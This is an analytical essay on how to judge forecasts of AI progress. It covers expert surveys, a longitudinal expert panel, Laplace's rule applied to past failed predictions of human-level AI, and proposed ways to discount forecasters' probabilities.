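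Researchers' answers also had smaller mismatches. When they were asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes, their median answer was 2020. When they were asked for the chance of this by 2026, their median answer was 50%. These answers are consistent only if AI had no chance of first gaining this ability between 2020 and 2026.

This instability makes changes in the surveys hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the forecast date moved from 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers learned from recent progress or fell back into the old habit of placing such machines 15 to 25 years away. In 2023, 2047 was 24 years away, just inside that range, while 2061 was 45 years away in 2016. Surveys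 of different people can't easily separate the two explanations, because a change in respondents can shift the date even if nobody changes their mind.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel addresses that problem by asking the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results, from 339 experts in AI and related fields. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel is young and most of its questions reach to 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken a few forecasts.

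Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

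A reader commented under the post that these percentages come from a set of only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one (7%). GPT-5.2 later solved five (33%). The median forecast of 14% amounted to two problems, and its error against 33% was 19 points, compared with 26 for the no-change rule. That gives a skill score of about 0.28, which will shrink if the final score for 2026 is higher. The experts beat the rule by expecting one more problem to be solved, when the actual increase was four. The reader also noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

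The panel did better on mathematics than other groups, but its forecast was still far off. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or give substantial help in solving one. This happened in 2026, with the Navier–Stokes problem. Scored as a plain yes or no, 60% gets a good Brier score of 0.16, against 1 for the no-change rule. But a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, which puts the median around 2037, about eleven years late. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had a median of about 2054 for a similar question, though theirs did not count AI that merely helped.

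The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also see who changes their mind. In spring 2026 it asked again how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. We would expect this result if the superforecasters had noticed how far they underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, but also if they had simply moved towards the experts' opinion.

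Many of the panel's forecasts can't show skill against a simple rule, whatever happens. The median expert expects people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies until 2040. That is almost exactly the current share, which is what a no-change rule would forecast. The share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, and a forecaster who expected it to recover would have risked doing worse than the rule. The superforecasters leaned that way, forecasting 10% for 2040.

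For the capacity of the largest data centres, the obvious baseline is the International Energy Agency's range. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and the agency had already projected between 62 and 108. An accurate expert forecast would show that the agency's range was sound. Showing that the experts had added anything would require comparing their forecast with the agency's central figure, recorded beforehand.

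## Do earlier failures show that today's predictions will fail?

Most of the panel's forecasts won't come due before 2030, and many experts put human-level AI later than that. People who want an opinion now often judge such forecasts by what happened to older ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. Earlier predictions of advanced AI failed.
2. Today's predictions are of the same kind.
3. The failure rate of a kind of prediction carries over to new predictions of that kind.
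4. So today's predictions will probably fail.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's AI chief, made this argument in May 2026. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he said AI researchers have a "long history" of taking a "widely optimistic view" of when machines would become more intelligent than people. Others use the argument against warnings about AI. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* carries the line "Doomsayers have a long track record of being wrong". Its examples include the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s.

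The economist Tyler Cowen turned the argument into a challenge: "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" In the passage Karnofsky quotes, Cowen adds that nobody should answer by picking thinkers famous for having been right. The condition is sound, but it must also exclude people famous for having been wrong, or the answer will rest on Simon and Minsky. Karnofsky chose his three science-fiction writers partly to meet Cowen's condition.

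Cowen also claims, more broadly, that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what they would bring, and that "no one is good at predicting" the medium-term or long-term results of such changes. Scott Alexander quotes this in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* and replies that when people have no idea when something will happen, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon". Cowen's claim is a good reason to give wide ranges, but not to predict later dates. Laplace's rule, which uses only the length of the wait, still gives a 22% chance of human-level AI by 2046. His examples also concern the consequences of a technology more than its arrival. For example, someone in 1460 could have predicted cheap books without predicting the Reformation.

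### Failed compared with what?

Every dated forecast of human-level AI that has come due has failed, so the no-change rule has beaten all of them. This counts heavily against someone who sounded as sure as Simon, but less against people who named a year without claiming certainty. Of the 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala collected, 15 had passed by 2012, and at most half have passed by now, because the median date is 2030. If each author named the year by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI, we should expect about half of the dates to pass without it, even if every author judged the odds perfectly.

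Earlier forecasters look better on other comparisons. In the 1972 poll, 46 of 63 experts correctly predicted that human-level machines would not exist by 1992. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected nine milestones to be reached by the end of 2022, and four were, while the group surveyed in 2022 underestimated the pace of progress. The predictions that really failed were confident forecasts that human-level AI was one or two decades away. LeCun's remark describes those forecasts fairly, but we can't learn much from them about forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue.

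Of Reason's two examples, Ehrlich's is better evidence than Russell's. Russell's odds amount to a 75% chance of extinction, which gets a Brier score of 0.56 (lower is better), against 0 for the no-change rule. But if extinction had happened, nobody would have been left to record it, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's bet against Caplan. Ehrlich's famine would have left plenty of witnesses, and it didn't come, so his failure is fair evidence. Luu found that Ehrlich then changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in the opening of his book, published direr predictions in 1990, and later denied having made predictions at all. From a quick look at well-known pessimists, Luu thought they had been no more accurate than the optimists.

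### Claims to be different

LeCun also defends the second step, that today's predictions are of the same kind as the old ones. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quotes him as seeing "nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one". He regards AI as another set of tools that makes people more efficient, and concludes that it won't cause mass unemployment. But the people he disagrees with predict that AI will be able to do the work itself, so grouping it with earlier tools assumes the point in dispute, that it will remain a tool.

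Separately, LeCun doubts the predictions because AI systems are "still not very good at reasoning". He said this in May, and the proofs that AI produced in the autumn have made it much less convincing. LeCun, who is himself executive chairman of an AI company, also gives the reasonable advice to ignore the heads of AI companies, because they have an interest in making their products look powerful.

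Measured trends, stated probabilities, and systems that already do much of the work all have older counterparts, though people who think today's forecasts are better usually cite them as reasons.

| Claimed difference | Earlier counterpart | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trends | In 1961 Minsky said that one computer was solving problems ten times as hard as two years before | METR publishes a scale and its margins of error, so other people can check the trend |
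| Stated probabilities | In 1965 Good called a machine far cleverer than people "more probable than not" by 2000 | Forecasters give numbers for several dates, and tournaments score them |
| Systems that do the work | By 1986 one expert system was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year | The same model can write software, translate and prove theorems |

Earlier forecasters were also confident that they had learned from their predecessors' mistakes. Michio Kaku wrote in 1997 that most predictions had failed because they reflected one person's narrow view. He based his own predictions on interviews with more than 150 scientists and called Kurzweil's "preposterous". Luu scored the part of Kaku's book that he read at 3% accuracy. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote more than any other futurist on Luu's list about why earlier futurists had been wrong. He thought they had underestimated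 spaceflight, so he predicted many space colonies by about 2010. Luu found that none of O'Neill's predictions that had come due were correct.

A claimed difference between today's predictions and earlier ones is more convincing if it concerns the step in the reasoning where the earlier ones went wrong. The histories that Muehlhauser read describe that step fairly consistently. Some early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have found the core of human thought. The programmer Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, but a few years later the methods that worked in small demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems. A 1982 magazine article used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a simple program work and assuming that an intelligent machine would follow.

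Today's trend lines bear on that weakness because they measure how success changes as tasks get longer. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four on every attempt. The programs of the 1960s had no comparable results. However, people had timed themselves on only 5 of the 19 tasks, and Naam's comparison with companies' own figures suggests that real work is harder for AI than the test tasks are. Someone who extrapolates from long software tasks to all human work is again assuming that success on some tasks will carry over to the rest, though from a much more advanced starting point.

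Cowen gives a different reason to doubt that old track records apply today. He writes that his whole life has passed without truly radical technological change. If he is right, and if AI ends that period, most of the predictions we can grade come from decades when the no-change rule was unusually accurate.

### Fifteen misses or one

The third step, that a failure rate carries over, needs a number. Laplace's rule supplies one, and the result depends almost entirely on how we count the 15 dated forecasts of human-level AI that had failed by 2012. After m misses and no hits, the chance that the next such forecast comes true is

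1/(m + 2)

If the 15 misses are independent, this is 1/17, or 6%. If they are one event, it is 1/3, or 33%. Statisticians have a standard formula for cases in between. For n results with an average correlation of r between any two of them,

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0 means that one forecast's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail or succeed together.

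| Correlation between the 15 misses | Effective number of misses | Chance that the next forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

The 6% at one end of the table is too low because all 15 people were predicting the same machine, and the 33% at the other end is too high because they named different years. A forecast for 1980 could have failed while one for 2000 succeeded, so the later misses added some evidence.

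To choose a number in between, a grader has to decide what the misses are evidence about. If the question is how soon human-level AI will arrive, the length of the wait matters, not the number of people who guessed. If the question is whether a way of forecasting works, the grader should count the separate assumptions that failed. Some founders assumed that chess would lead to everything else. Moravec and Waltz assumed that enough computing power would produce human-level AI. Many people gave a year and no reason. If the 15 misses rested on three assumptions like these, the chance that the next forecast is right would be 1/5, or 20%, and the misses would be weaker evidence against a forecast that relied on none of the three.

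The grader also has to decide whether to include forecasts of other events, some of which came true. Laplace's rule gives (hits + 1)/(forecasts + 2), so the 2016 survey's four hits out of nine milestones give 5/11, or 45%. Those milestones were also related to one another, and most were much easier than human-level AI, so 45% is generous for a forecast of human-level AI. Still, the estimate ranges from 6% to 45% depending on which forecasts are counted, so the argument settles little until someone makes that choice.

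### The same argument in the other direction

An argument of the same form leads to the opposite conclusion, that AI will probably advance faster than today's forecasters expect, because recent forecasts often underestimated AI progress and today's are similar. Muehlhauser quotes an early version from Claude Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that people extend the past in a straight line although technology grows exponentially, and that their prophecies "more often than not, are far too conservative". He added that they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. Using Shannon's rule to shorten the AI forecasts of his day would have made them worse, since most of the famous ones already predicted success too early. Shannon didn't apply it that way, and thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off.

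The modern evidence includes the 2021 contest on mathematics problems, the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, the 2022 survey of researchers, and Cotra's forecast of January 2026. If we count these as four independent cases of forecasts that were too slow, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance (83%) that the next one will also be too slow. If we count them as one surprise about language models, the chance is 2/3 (67%). The objection to counting 15 misses separately also applies to counting these four cases separately.

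The list of slow forecasts also leaves out forecasts that were too fast. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on one programming benchmark. With those two added, 5 of the 8 forecasts (63%) were too slow. Adding the 18 promises about self-driving cars that Brooks collected, none of which came true, would reverse the result, though those came from executives with products to sell. Questions about benchmarks are also a biased sample, because people tend to choose benchmarks on which scores are rising.

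Forecasters can learn from their errors, which weakens the claim that their next forecast will be wrong in the same way. Cotra found two problems with hers. She had relied mainly on the long-run trend of about two doublings a year, whereas the rate since 2024 would have given a horizon of 43 hours by the end of 2026, and the rate in 2025 alone would have given 54. She had also counted growth from January, although the model with the five-hour horizon came out in November. She concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. A reader who now adjusted her forecast upward because past forecasts were too slow would be correcting the same mistake twice. Nobody can tell whether she has overcorrected, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

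If an expert predicts human-level AI by 2050, the old failures suggest a later date and the recent surprises suggest an earlier one, so a person who uses only one of these arguments can move the date in whichever direction they like. The conflict shrinks if we separate two kinds of claim. Many of the forecasts that were too slow concerned measured quantities, such as test scores, while those that were too fast were mostly about what a given level of progress would be enough to achieve. Moravec made both errors, since cheap computing arrived before his dates and human-level AI didn't come with it.

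### What extra effort adds

AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people give for distrusting AI forecasts and judged such forecasts to be "less reliable than many kinds of prediction, though still potentially fairly informative". The forecasts differ by up to a century, so many must be far off, but the middle of a widely scattered group can still be useful. Experts also predict well in some fields. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, and chemists can predict how reactions will turn out. AI seems closer to the subjects on which experts do badly, though AI Impacts had not studied how badly. The only large bias it found plausible is towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish their forecasts.

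Karnofsky is more hopeful. He argues that his three writers mostly guessed off the cuff and still did tolerably well, while today's forecasts of *transformative AI* (AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) come from surveys of hundreds of researchers and from reports that took thousands of hours. The people who wrote these reports have also practised matching their stated confidence to how often they are right. He expects all this to help. He also thinks past forecasters were often overconfident, but that this doesn't mean they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

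Luu draws the opposite conclusion. He disputes the grades, but his main objection is to the idea that effort of this kind helps. In his view, the new reports use the futurists' old methods and add probabilities at the end, when the numbers should come from a deep understanding of the subject. His example is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate the computing power needed to train transformative AI. By Luu's account, its probability of transformative AI by 2100 ran from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and people without deep expertise in chips made that estimate of future computing prices. He thinks such a model deserves less trust than an honest guess because it hides how uncertain its inputs are.

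Later events give both Luu and Karnofsky some support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, revised calculations moved the forecast's median from 2053 to 2043, and even that now feels late. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs against five years of data and found that the forecast had underestimated the growth of *effective compute*, which combines spending, hardware and better algorithms. Luu was right that the inputs were weak. But he had also accused Karnofsky of rounding everything towards his preferred conclusion, and on this central input the error went the other way. Neither man stressed that listing the report's assumptions would let someone like Crox find out which one had failed, which is impossible with a year that a science-fiction writer mentioned in passing.

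Karnofsky wants to know whether the possibility deserves attention, while Luu wants to know which forecasts to believe. Karnofsky says that even a record like Heinlein's would be enough to justify attention. Luu finds 10%, 50% and 80% by 2100 all plausible as guesses but wouldn't place much faith in any of them. A person could agree with Luu that the published dates are poor and with Karnofsky that governments should prepare, because a modest chance of a very large event can justify preparation.

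### A fair discount

Past error is a reason to adjust today's forecasts, and an adjustment has a size. For a probability, one simple method is to move the forecaster's figure part of the way towards a baseline:

Adjusted probability = w × forecaster's probability + (1 − w) × baseline's probability

The weight w is 1 for a forecaster we trust completely and 0 for one who adds nothing to the baseline. The past record can supply it. Karnofsky reports that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000 were accurate, and that Muehlhauser reads them as claiming 90% to 95% confidence. Suppose they claimed 95%, and that an informed outsider would have given the same forecasts 30% on average. The weight that would have corrected them is

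w = (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.23

If a similar forecaster now claims 95% for something with a baseline of 10%, the adjusted figure is 0.23 × 95% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 30%. That is far below 95% but still three times the baseline. The weight w of 0.23 depends on the guess that outsiders would have given Kahn and Wiener's forecasts a 30% chance. If outsiders would have given them 45%, Kahn and Wiener added nothing and w is zero. A cut this large is meant for people who claim near-certainty, because someone who says 50% has already made much of the correction.

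In work last updated in 2020, AI Impacts estimated that making a voluntary public statement rather than answering a survey moves the median forecast date less than a decade earlier, and that belonging to an optimistic group moves it around two decades earlier. Those figures suit forecasts of distant events. Adding 20 years to a forecast of 2029 would imply that its author knows almost nothing about the next three years, so it seems more sensible to adjust in proportion to the wait. Adding two decades to a typical wait of 30 years lengthens it by two thirds, and the same proportion turns a wait of three years into five.

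Predictions should also be discounted only once for past failures. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, in part because many had learned from the early failures. Anyone who then pushed those experts' dates back to allow for the hype of the 1960s would have corrected for it twice. Sceptics' probabilities should be adjusted for their record too, moving up towards the baseline if their past "not yet" came too late to be useful.

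Once a forecaster has enough results, they are the best basis for adjusting that forecaster's later predictions. In August, the *AI 2027* team's working estimate was that events were moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places a year ahead would take 16 months, so a fair reader would add four months to the date rather than reject the forecast. For the speed of AI research, METR's November estimate implies a pace of about 1.26 times the scenario's. If that holds, a year in the scenario would take about nine and a half months, and correcting for past error would make the predicted date earlier.
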